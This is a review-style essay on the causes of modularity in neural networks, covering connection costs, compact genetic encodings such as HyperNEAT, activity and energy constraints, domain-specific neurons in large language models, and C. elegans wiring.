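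In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) found that Q rose during training even in recurrent networks with only an L1 penalty. It rose more when the penalty also accounted for distance and how easily signals could spread between units. Sparse wiring raises Q by itself, so the rise under L1 alone is weaker evidence that L1 creates modules.

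The search process may also matter. Mutations in Clune and colleagues' experiments could delete a whole connection and later restore it. Gradient descent weakens connections gradually, and a unit whose weights reach zero too early may never recover. Liu and colleagues found that even with a penalty on connection length, gradient descent could get stuck with long connections that swapping units would have removed. Clune and colleagues' networks were also much smaller, with at most eight, four and two units in their three hidden layers. Their units were nearly binary, so they could not carry graded mixtures of signals as easily as ReLU units can.

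A better experiment would evolve some networks and train others by gradient descent, using the same task and network size. Each network would have a penalty on the number of connections, an L1 penalty, activity-dependent noise or no addition. Researchers would remove dead units, compare networks with the same accuracy and number of connections, and disable each group of units to see whether only one output suffered. If L1 produced modules under evolution but not under gradient descent, the search process would explain the conflict. If L1 failed under both but the penalty on the number of connections succeeded, the form of the penalty would explain it.

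An experiment to separate noise from connection costs should fix the number of connections in some of the evolving networks, so that mutations could move connections but not add or remove them. A penalty on the number of connections would then have no effect. If noise still moved connections from between the channels to within them, it would be a separate cause of modularity. If it did not, noise probably increased modularity in the other experiments by making networks sparse.

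## Does a compact encoding produce separate modules or only repeated patterns?

A small genome can describe a large network only if the network has some regularity, such as repetition or symmetry. *Does Aligning Phenotypic and Genotypic Modularity Improve the Evolution of Neural Networks?* (Huizinga, Mouret and Clune, 2016) defines regularity as how compressible a structure's description is. A genome can describe a regular structure by specifying one part and how to reuse it.

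Modularity is different from regularity. A network in which every unit connects to every other is perfectly regular but has no modules. Two circuits with no links between them are perfectly modular, even if they are so unlike that a description of one doesn't help to describe the other.

### Forty neurons in 96 bits

Suppose a network has 40 neurons and each can connect to any of the 40, including itself. A list of which connections exist takes 40 × 40 = 1,600 bits. Now suppose the neurons come in four types, ten of each, and whether two neurons connect depends only on their types. Each neuron's type takes two bits to specify, or 80 bits for all 40. A table of which types connect to which takes another 4 × 4 = 16 bits, so the whole description takes 96 bits.

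Here are two possible tables. A 1 means that neurons of the row's type connect to neurons of the column's type.

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The left table connects each type only to itself. This gives four separate modules and a Q of 0.75, the maximum for four modules. The right table has the same number of connections, 400, but each type connects only to the next one in a loop. No division of this network has a Q above zero. A table filled with 1s would connect every type to every type, and its highest Q would also be zero.

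A compact encoding can produce separate modules but does not have to. Each of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible tables takes 16 bits, and only one connects every type to itself alone. But a module can contain several types, and about 6 per cent of the tables divide the types into groups with no connections between them. Some of these tables leave a type with no connections at all.

A preference for even shorter descriptions wouldn't help produce separate modules. "Connect each type to itself" is a short rule, but "connect each type to the next" is about as short. The rule for all-to-all wiring is shorter still, because it doesn't need types or labels.

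But all 65,536 networks are highly regular. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) measures regularity by counting the ways to rearrange a network's units without changing its wiring. In the example, any two neurons of the same type can swap places, so each network has at least (10!)⁴ such rearrangements, or about 10²⁶.

Regularity can be useful without modules. Tonelli and Mouret evolved networks that could learn simple associations, then tested them on associations not used during evolution. The most regular networks learned these best, regardless of their encoding. Encodings inspired by development also improved learning. Mouret (2015), in *Evolutionary Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explains that development makes evolution more likely to repeat a learning structure than to specialise it.

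### How HyperNEAT turns positions into connections

HyperNEAT can be used to test whether compact rules lead to modules. In this method, a small evolved network calculates the weight between two neurons from their positions, and the program leaves out the connection if the weight is close enough to zero.

The units of the small network use functions that create patterns. A sine wave produces repetition, and a bell-shaped Gaussian curve produces symmetry. Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, give the example of a weight that depends on the horizontal distance between two neurons:

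$$w = e^{-(x_2 - x_1)^2}$$

A neuron at position 0 then receives a weight of 1 from the neuron directly in line with it and 0.37 from neurons at −1 and 1. The same rule works for any number of neurons, and one mutation can change all their connections at once. HyperNEAT is therefore good at regular problems. Clune, Stanley and colleagues found in *On the performance of indirect encoding across the continuum of regularity* that it outperformed direct encodings as problems became more regular.

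Separating the two sides of the retina task is harder for such a rule. Suppose the dividing line is at 0. Neurons at −0.1 and 0.1 are close together but on opposite sides, while neurons at −0.1 and −1 are farther apart but on the same side. A rule that depends only on distance can't remove the connection between the first pair and keep the one between the second. The small network has to combine the two neurons' positions to detect whether the dividing line falls between them.

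Evolution seldom found such a rule. In 2010, Clune, Beckmann and two colleagues reported that HyperNEAT failed to produce modular networks on problems where modules should help. Performance improved when the researchers imposed modularity, so the encoding could work with modular wiring even though the search didn't find it unaided.

### Starting with local connections

In standard HyperNEAT, one output of the small network determines both whether a connection exists and how strong it is. The network can remove a connection only by making its weight small, which may distort the pattern of the other weights. Verbancsics and Stanley suspected that this was part of the problem, so they added a second output to determine whether a connection exists and used the first only to set its strength.

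They also seeded some runs with local connectivity. The small networks in the first generation already contained Gaussian functions of distance, which allowed connections only between neurons in nearly the same position. One seed applied this limit along all three axes of the layout, and another along only the left-right axis. Evolution could later change or remove these functions.

The task was a version of the retina task with two outputs, one for each side, so the network never had to combine the answers. Each method had 100 runs of 5,000 generations.

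| Method | Runs that found a perfect network |
|---|---|
| Standard HyperNEAT, low threshold for connections | 2% |
| Standard HyperNEAT, high threshold | 12% |
| Standard HyperNEAT, weights seeded with locality | 0% |
| Threshold that rises with distance | 0% |
| Second output, no seed | 12% |
| Second output, locality on all axes | 67% |
| Second output, locality on the left-right axis | 91% |

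The two successful methods also separated the left and right sides. They produced networks with no connections between the sides in 64 per cent of runs with locality on all axes, and in 85 per cent of runs with locality on the left-right axis. Every other method did this in less than a quarter of its runs.

The last three methods used the same compact encoding, so compactness can't explain the difference between them. Runs without the seed could have evolved the same Gaussian functions, which were among the available building blocks, but they usually ended with nearly full connectivity. Verbancsics and Stanley suggest that the first steps towards local wiring don't raise fitness on this task.

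The left-right seed also contained a strong hint, because the task divides along that axis. Even so, simply forcing connections to be short didn't work. The threshold that rose with distance produced networks that looked more modular, but it pushed the weights to extremes, because a long connection survived only if its weight was large.

### A connection cost, and two unlike halves

Selection can also make compactly encoded networks more modular. *Evolving neural networks that are both modular and regular* (2014), an earlier paper by Huizinga, Mouret and Clune, combined HyperNEAT with the connection cost that had produced modules under a direct encoding. Its networks were significantly more modular, more regular and better at their tasks than those from HyperNEAT alone. They also beat a version of HyperNEAT designed to encourage modularity.

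In that work, the patterns that counted as objects on the left of the retina were mirror images of those on the right, so an encoding could describe one detector and use a short rule to reflect it for the other side. Unrelated detectors need separate descriptions, so a compact encoding makes it easy to build two modules only if they are similar.

In 2016, Huizinga and colleagues changed the task so that half of the objects on the left differed from those on the right, and ran each treatment 30 times. The connection cost no longer produced a clean split and didn't improve performance. A clean split would have scored the maximum Q of 0.5. They suggest that even if evolution found the split, it couldn't improve the two sides further without introducing irregularities that broke the split again.

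A change to the genome solved the problem. When the small network had separate sets of outputs for the left and right sides, most runs reached a Q of 0.5 and a perfect score, even though connections between the sides were still possible. The change reduced reuse somewhat but let evolution change each side separately. In this experiment, the modules came from making the description less uniform. Using separate sets of outputs for the top and bottom instead made the resulting network less modular than plain HyperNEAT did.

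It is less clear whether the genome's divisions must match the network's. When the researchers forbade connections between left and right, the genome that was divided into top and bottom also performed well.

They then tried a harder task, in which one network had to make a six-legged robot walk forwards and backwards, turn left and right, jump and crouch. Selecting for a high Q in the robot's network raised Q but made the robot perform worse than it did with plain HyperNEAT. Selecting for a high Q in the small network that served as its genome also made it perform worse. Selecting for a high Q in both networks improved performance. The useful modules did not correspond to the six skills, and a hand-made division with one module per skill gave no benefit. Even the best networks performed far worse than networks evolved for one skill at a time.

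### Repeated links between ready-made modules

Hamidi and colleagues copied the modules themselves and used a genomic network to generate only the links between them. The genomic network's main advantage was its small size. A network needs 39 modules to solve their memory tasks for up to 40 digits. With 80 neurons per module, the 38 sets of links between neighbouring modules contain 243,200 weights. The genomic network that generated them had, by a rough count, about 3,000 adjustable values.

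The generated links were significantly more robust than directly trained links only for modules with fewer than 60 neurons. For larger modules, the directly trained links were robust too. Each set of generated links had a simple internal pattern. Three to seven components were enough to reconstruct it with 90 per cent fidelity, while a random set of links between modules of 80 neurons would need about 40.

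These results concern regularity rather than modularity, because the researchers built the modules by hand. The modules also aren't very separate, since every neuron in one module can connect to every neuron in the next, so about half of all possible connections run between modules. The network is more like a chain of identical stages than a set of densely connected groups with few links between them.

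### Building with a shaky hand

Noise during development might favour modules, because a part that can be built reliably is worth reusing. Rieffel (2006), in *On the Relationship between Environmental Noise and Modular Hierarchies*, studied this in a model developed earlier with Jordan Pollack. The model evolved brick structures, not neural networks. Each genome was a list of instructions for a simulated builder that moved around and placed bricks. Each brick landed a small random distance from its intended position.

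The program built each structure ten times and averaged the scores. Every ten generations, it searched for structures that had high fitness, held together and came out much the same each time. It added these to a library, and later genomes could use them as finished parts.

Building from finished parts helps because fewer placements can go wrong. Suppose each placement has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the structure. A structure of 100 single bricks then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of success. If the builder uses ten finished parts of ten bricks each, there are only ten placements, and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent.

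Rieffel compared structures of similar fitness that had evolved with errors of up to 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent of a brick's width. With more noise, evolution was slower and the structures contained fewer distinct modules. Modules appeared about as many times in total, so each one was repeated more often on average. The evidence is weaker than the number of structures suggests, because all 321 came from only 21 runs and those from the same run are probably related.

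Construction noise thus increased repetition in this model, but the modules came from the library. The library also let the builder put down a finished part without repeating the steps that made it. An embryo lacks this advantage because it has to grow every copy from the beginning, with new chances for error each time.

### Locality, lineage and copying

Supporters of the genome explanation can reply that a genome works through growing cells, and that growth has constraints these general compression methods leave out. A nerve fibre can reach nearby cells more easily. Cells descended from the same ancestor often share active genes and may stay close together. Duplication can copy a working circuit along with its internal connections. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* describes encodings in which a simulated developmental process produces modules by applying the same rules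 repeatedly. Different compact encodings may therefore favour different kinds of wiring. Suchorzewski and Clune (2011) also raise this possibility in *A novel generative encoding for evolving modular, regular and scalable networks*.

Cell lineages could produce the left table in the example of 40 neurons. Suppose four founder cells each have ten descendants, and each founder passes on a different surface marker. If every marker binds only to itself, neurons connect only to their relatives, and the network has four modules. But if every marker binds to the next one, the same lineages produce the loop in the right table. Whether the lineages become modules therefore depends on the binding rules. Brains also need connections between different groups, for instance from the retina to the midbrain.

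Locality doesn't guarantee modules either. If neurons are spread evenly and each connects only to its neighbours, the network has no natural boundaries, as in the plain ring in the first section. Boundaries also require something else, such as gaps between groups of cells or a task with separable parts.

The reply makes it plausible that development helps to produce modules, but through local growth rather than a compact genome. If local growth is the cause, an organism with a much larger genome and the same growth rules should have modules too. The experiments by Verbancsics and Stanley fit this view, because their seed added only a few units to the genome but greatly increased the number of modular networks. Because local connections are short and need little wiring, evidence that locality matters supports the wiring explanation as much as the genome explanation.

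### The same picture from two searches

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that gave the same outputs but came from very different searches. HyperNEAT uses this type of network as a genome, but here each network drew a picture by taking in a pixel's position and returning its colour. Each hidden unit's activity across all positions also forms a picture, which makes it easy to see what the unit does.

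The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. The process had no overall goal. The networks that drew the pictures started small and gradually gained units and connections. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performed the same computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

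In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained throughout. Some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final output, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other pictures, and the trained networks were still disorganised with ReLU units.

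They call the evolved representation unified and factored. "Unified" means that the network stores shared information once and reuses it, as it does for the two sides of the skull, which is a form of regularity. "Factored" means that independent features don't interfere with each other, which is close to functional modularity. Their evidence comes mainly from looking at the units and the effects of changing weights, so it doesn't show whether the wiring was modular.

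Both networks produced the same picture with the same layered architecture, so neither the final task nor the available connections can explain the difference between them. That leaves the search process as a whole, including its goal, its starting point and the way it changed the network. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a compact encoding, because both searches used the same type of network to describe the picture. Human taste may also have contributed to the difference, since people tend to like symmetrical pictures.

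Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder pictures, without human visitors. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed goal matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, though a larger network isn't necessarily less modular.

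Kumar and colleagues also distinguish a good representation from a short one. The shortest network that draws a skull might have no separate control for the jaw or an eye, because a single picture never shows them moving. In Picbreeder, symmetry and a simple face appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull, and visitors often changed what they were trying to breed. The useful divisions in the evolved network may therefore come more from changing goals than from compactness.

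## Is a modular task enough to make a trained network modular?

Kumar and colleagues trained their network to draw only one picture, so the task did little to favor keeping the eyes separate from the mouth. Many other tasks have clearly separate parts, and on these gradient descent might produce modules without noise, goals that change, or a wiring penalty like the one in brain-inspired modular training.

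A modular task was not enough in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, where networks trained for accuracy alone mixed their four unrelated channels. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result for recurrent networks that had to remember two independent signals. Their units responded to mixtures of the two signals unless training also reduced the information shared by two groups of units.

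Training for accuracy does not discourage a network from mixing signals, since later layers can separate them again. But some very general limits on neurons can make mixing inefficient.

### Activity that can't be negative

A neuron can't fire fewer than zero times per second. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that this limit, combined with a need to save energy, can make each neuron respond to only one variable.

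Suppose that two independent variables, e₁ and e₂, each vary evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron follows e₁ alone, and another follows the mixture 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Both signals have a variance of ⅓, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But the pure signal never falls below −1, while the mixture can fall to −1.4. To keep their activity from going negative, the neurons need constant offsets of 1 and 1.4. If energy is the average squared activity, it equals the variance plus the square of the offset:

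$$\text{pure: } \tfrac{1}{3} + 1^2 = 1.33 \qquad\qquad \text{mixed: } \tfrac{1}{3} + 1.4^2 = 2.29$$

The mixed neuron uses 72 per cent more energy to carry a signal of the same variance. Similar offsets helped explain why multiplicative noise favoured separate channels in ReLU networks.

Whittington and colleagues also trained linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables. They penalised negative activity, high activity and large weights. With all three penalties, the networks developed a separate sub-network for each variable. If any one was missing, the units responded to mixtures of variables. Without the penalty on weights, a network could reduce its activity and compensate with stronger outgoing connections. Penalties that only made the networks sparse did not separate the variables.

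Deep networks with ReLU units also separated the variables, but not always in every layer. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers mixed the variables and only the later ones separated them. The proof applies only where activity is a linear function of the variables, and the early layers still had to undo the cubing.

The theory explains why neurons specialise, but not why they would form large groups, because it doesn't determine how many neurons a module should have. Four neurons, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight of a single neuron, together send the same signal and use the same energy as that neuron.

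### Which combinations of values occur

Whittington and colleagues assumed that the variables were independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that modularity doesn't require independence, and depends mostly on whether the variables can take extreme values at the same time.

The exact condition applies to a linear network that must reproduce its variables perfectly, with no negative activity and as little energy as possible. Take two variables, s₁ and s₂, that each average zero, and choose their signs so that neither extends further below zero than above it. The best network uses separate neurons for them if and only if every mixture with non-zero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

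$$\left(\min\,(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2)\right)^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 \langle s_1 s_2 \rangle > (w_1 \min s_1)^2 + (w_2 \min s_2)^2$$

The first term is the squared offset a mixed neuron would need. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared offsets of two separate neurons. The remaining term accounts for correlation, where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product of the two variables.

The table shows this test on two small data sets, with both weights equal to 1. The four combinations in each set are equally common, so the average product is zero.

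| Combinations of s₁ and s₂ that occur | Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | Left side | Right side | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | −2 | 4 | 2 | separate |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | mixed |

The variables are uncorrelated in both sets, and each ranges from −1 to 1. But in the second set, one variable is always zero when the other is at an extreme. A neuron that mixes the two therefore needs a smaller offset, so mixing saves energy.

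Correlation alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) make up 80 per cent of the first set. The variables now have a correlation of 0.6, but all four corners still occur, so separate neurons remain best.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in nonlinear networks with a "what" and "where" task similar to Bullinaria's. Each image had one bright pixel, and the network had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden layer separated them, but only with the limits on activity and energy. Removing the combinations of answers at the corners of the range made the units mix the answers, but removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners, even when the answers were equally dependent on each other in both cases.

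The theory may also explain conflicting results from two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In one experiment, the cells' firing patterns shifted towards rewards, while in the other they continued to represent only space. The rewards in the first experiment stayed in fixed places for the day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, the animals sometimes searched for randomly placed rewards, so every combination was possible. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to track both position and distance from a reward. The networks represented the two in separate units as long as some rooms had random rewards, and mixed them when every room had fixed ones.

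Under the exact condition, a combination that occurs once in a million examples matters as much as a common one, because the network must reproduce both perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, very rare combinations stopped mattering.

These experiments suggest that a modular task is not enough on its own to make a network modular, but that little beyond ordinary training may be needed. ReLU units already prevent negative activity and weight decay is standard, so only the penalty on activity is unusual. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* also found that preventing negative activity matters. Its networks learned many tasks and reused certain patterns of activity across them. When activity could not be negative, clusters of units produced these patterns, and disabling a cluster impaired some abilities but not others.

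### The same input in different contexts

In a context-dependent task, the correct response to an input depends on the situation, unlike in the retina task, where a pixel always has the same meaning. For example, a network might have to sort objects by colour in one context and by shape in another. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that networks could develop specialised groups of units for such tasks without any anatomical constraints, but did so only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers could describe it.

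A likely reason is that a network with a low-dimensional input must itself combine the features with the context, which it can do by using different units in each context. A high-dimensional input can already contain these combinations, so the network can use them directly. If this is right, two networks that need to give the same answers could differ in modularity because the problem is represented differently in their inputs.

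Johnston and Fusi also studied modules that share units. A network can keep two kinds of information separate in the same units by representing them in perpendicular directions of its overall activity. In the simplest case, one variable raises the activity of two units together, and a second variable raises one unit's activity and lowers the other's. The sum of the two activities then depends only on the first variable, and their difference depends only on the second.

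The way a network learns also affects its structure. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* compares "rich" learning, in which training reorganises the hidden layers, with "lazy" learning, in which it mostly adjusts how later layers use their output. On a context-dependent image task, the hidden layers developed a structure that matched the task under rich learning but not under lazy learning, so the task alone did not determine how the networks were organised.

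### Separate wiring with shared functions

Béna and Goodman's two-digit experiment, described in the first section, showed that a modular task often doesn't give each module its own function, even when the network starts with modular wiring. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of this work with 100 units per module, shows how sparse the links between modules may need to be for the modules to specialise.

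They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they retrained a small output layer to see how well it could identify each digit from one module. Second, they looked for the weights that were most useful for each digit. Third, they checked how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. On the retraining and activity measures, specialisation rose only when Q exceeded 0.49, a level at which fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between the modules were present.

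That still allows nearly 100 connections in each direction, although each module needs to send only one bit. Training did not penalise extra communication, so the modules could also share information about the digits themselves.

In their later work, Béna and Goodman found that scarce resources encouraged specialisation. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when each became too small to recognise both digits alone. When each module received its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered most. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly related, because recognising one then revealed a lot about the other.

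Specialisation also changed while a network was running. If the modules had many connections between them, specialisation fell as soon as they began to communicate. It then stayed roughly constant when the images were steady, but kept falling when they were noisy, since each new exchange could provide more information. The same network can therefore look modular at first and mixed a few steps later.

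### Learning the same operation twice

A unit can take part in several computations through different connections, so it may be better to look for modules among the weights than among groups of units. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) did this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. They then trained a mask to remove as many weights as possible while leaving the network able to perform one sub-task.

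In one task, networks had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, and give the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs, but fewer in the hidden layers. The networks had therefore specialised to some extent without any added pressure for modules.

In another task, the networks had to add two pairs of numbers separately. The researchers removed all the weights that the mask for the first pair had kept. In an ordinary feedforward network, this cut accuracy on the first pair from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second pair was still 94 per cent. In a recurrent network, accuracy was 2 per cent on the first pair and 100 per cent on the second.

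This is strong evidence of separate modules, but the task made separation easy. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs, and the feedforward network received only one pair at a time. The solution is also wasteful, because the networks learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether operations use the same inputs and outputs than on whether the operations are alike.

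They suggest that reuse is difficult because a network would have to carry different numbers to the same adder and then send each result to the right place. The weights that carry the numbers usually also transform them, so the numbers may arrive in a form the adder can't use. A compact genome could avoid this problem by describing one adder and building it twice, whereas ordinary gradient descent has to learn each copy separately.

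In a further experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, so the network could have reused the later layers. Instead it duplicated work, sharing few weights between tasks until it had almost no free ones left. Béna and Goodman's modules also duplicated work when they had spare capacity, and stopped learning to recognise both digits when they became too small.

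A mask can make a network look more modular than it is, because the weights it selects are sufficient for a sub-task but may not be the ones the network normally uses. Béna and Goodman note that masks can find working sub-networks even among random weights, although those in trained networks perform much better. Csordás and colleagues' test with the two pairs is more convincing, because they removed the weights selected for one sub-task and tested the network on the other.

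### Recombining parts for new tasks

Modules would be especially useful if a network could combine them in ways it had never practised. A task that can include or leave out each of ten parts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and one with 30 parts has more than a billion.

In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a modular system can identify the parts of a task from demonstrations without seeing an exponential number of combinations. In experiments that met these conditions, systems trained on many related tasks found modules that they could recombine for new tasks.

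However, the proof identifies the modules only up to a linear transformation. If the true modules are A and B, a system might learn A + B and A − B. It can still recover A by adding the two and halving the result, and B by subtracting them and halving, so it can perform every task that needs A or B. But neither of its modules corresponds to a single part of the task. Good performance on new combinations therefore doesn't show that a network has separated the parts.

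Built-in modules may not be necessary for recombination either. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* found that standard networks could handle new combinations if they had enough units and data and the training examples covered the range of tasks adequately. In the networks that succeeded, a linear decoder could recover the parts of a task from the hidden activity. But a linear decoder could also recover A and B from two units that carried A + B and A − B, so this result is evidence that the hidden activity contains the information and doesn't show that separate units hold each part.

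### Specialised neurons in large language models

Early studies of larger trained networks looked for modules in the wiring. Filan and colleagues titled their 2020 paper *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, but renamed it *Clusterability in Neural Networks* in 2021. The clusters they found were hardly modules, and Csordás and colleagues pointed out that nobody had linked such clusters to particular functions.

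In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four cognitive domains: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. In humans, each domain relies on a largely separate network of brain regions.

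For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how strongly its activity affected the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron whose activity differs between the problems but doesn't affect the answer scores zero. They then compared the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model.

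Two tasks from the same domain shared, on average, 12.9 per cent of the neurons that either task used, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. Shuffling the domain labels did not produce a comparable gap. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without knowing the domains, nearly recovered all four. The domains mostly used different neurons in the same middle and late layers, although language also used many neurons in the early layers.

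If two tasks each have 2,000 important neurons, these percentages mean that they share about 460 when they are in the same domain and about 120 when they are in different domains. Two random sets of that size would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more important neurons than they would by chance, but even tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of them.

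To test whether these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity while the model performed a different task. They used the activity the neuron would have had on the other version of the problem, which had a different answer. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons changed | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
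| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The damage was selective in every domain. Models without the language neurons' normal activity made grammatical errors but could still largely reason. Models with altered physical reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Setting the neurons' activity to zero or to its average gave similar results.

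This is the best evidence so far that functional modularity can emerge in large networks. Earlier results were less clear. According to Han and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found neurons that were necessary for language, but had mixed results when they looked for similar groups for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues (2026) found some separation between grammatical tasks and tasks that require reasoning or knowledge, but treated all the reasoning and knowledge tasks as one category.

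Some of the overlap within domains may come from the format of the tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two worked examples followed by a question. This is a concern because Csordás and colleagues' networks shared weights mainly where tasks had the same inputs and outputs. Han and colleagues found that similar meanings in the prompts could not explain all of the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, a much older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks, but GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in size and training.

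Han and colleagues argue that saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation, because language models aren't penalised for having more active neurons. They suggest that using separate neurons instead prevents computations from interfering with one another. A detective story may require a model to parse the grammar, infer people's motives and represent the crime scene at the same time, and these computations could disrupt one another if they used the same neurons. Learning one skill could also overwrite another.

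Interference is a plausible explanation, and it resembles what Bullinaria found in small networks trained with squared error. But Han and colleagues studied finished models and did not vary how they were trained, so their results can't separate the effect of the task from those of weight decay, random batches or model design. The team also didn't measure whether the neurons for one domain connect more densely to one another, so the evidence is only for functional modularity.

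### Modules that engineers build in

Some language models have modules before training starts. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Engineers mainly use this design to save computation. The existence of the experts is not evidence about whether modules emerge by themselves, though what each expert learns to do might be.

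Built-in modules don't always specialise. *On the specialization of neural modules* explains that a modular design can guarantee that a network combines its parts' outputs, but not that each part learns a useful sub-task. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) found that an undivided network outperformed an ordinary modular one on a task built from sine waves. The modular design did best only when its modules were initialised to match different parts of the problem. If gradient descent struggles to assign sub-tasks to existing modules, it is less surprising that it often fails to create modules from scratch.

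However, giving experts particular roles can work. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that trained experts to specialise as brain networks do. Its model reasoned as well as before and was easier to interpret and steer.

### Could the measure be at fault?

Perhaps many trained networks have modules that researchers miss because they use the wrong measure. Lange and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They grouped the units of their 249 digit-recognition networks using eight measures of similarity. Four "upstream" measures compare how units respond to inputs, and four "downstream" measures compare how units affect the output or the loss.

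Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups of units, but upstream and downstream measures produced different ones. For example, an upstream measure may group two units because both respond to a curve at the top of an image, while a downstream measure may separate them because one raises the score for "2" and the other raises the score for "9".

Some of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it can't be evidence that training produced modules. Lange and colleagues also doubt whether digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution. The disagreement might be smaller on a task with clearly separate parts, such as the retina task.

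Han and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their score multiplies an upstream quantity, the change in a neuron's activity, by a downstream one, the neuron's influence on the answer. They also changed the neurons' activity and measured which abilities suffered. Small networks that look mixed on one measure might look more modular in a test like this.

But the choice of measure can't explain all the failures. Whittington and colleagues used the same measure on networks with and without limits on energy and activity, and it detected separate sub-networks only when all the limits were present. The measure used on the four-channel networks also found modules in those trained with activity-dependent noise. So the measures in these experiments could detect modules, but training on a modular task was not enough to produce them.

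## Which explanation fits brains and other organisms?

Evidence from organisms is harder to interpret than evidence from simulations, because nobody can rerun biological evolution with one cause removed. But the four explanations predict strong modularity in different places, and differences between some organisms help to test them.

| Explanation | Modularity should be strong where | Modularity should be weak where |
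|---|---|---|
| Task | demands vary separately, over time or all at once | demands are constant or inseparable |
| Wiring | connections are long or expensive | connections cost almost nothing |
| Noise | parts are unreliable and the task is separable | signals are reliable |
| Genome | the genome is far too small to list the connections | the genome has room for every connection |

### A worm whose genome has room to spare

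The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that its genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a table with one bit for every pair of neurons needs only 302², or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. Even with eight bits per pair to record connection strength, the table would fill less than half a per cent of the genome. A full list for the human brain would be hundreds of thousands of times too long for the human genome. If modules arose only because genomes are too small to list every connection, the worm's nervous system shouldn't have any modules.

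The nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does have modules. In *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, Pan, Chatterjee and Sinha (2010) calculated the modularity score Q for nearly all of the worm's neurons, leaving out those that control its throat. They then shuffled the connections at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same.

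| Connections | Q in the worm | Average Q after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 0.472 | 0.307 |
| Gap junctions | 0.657 | 0.519 |
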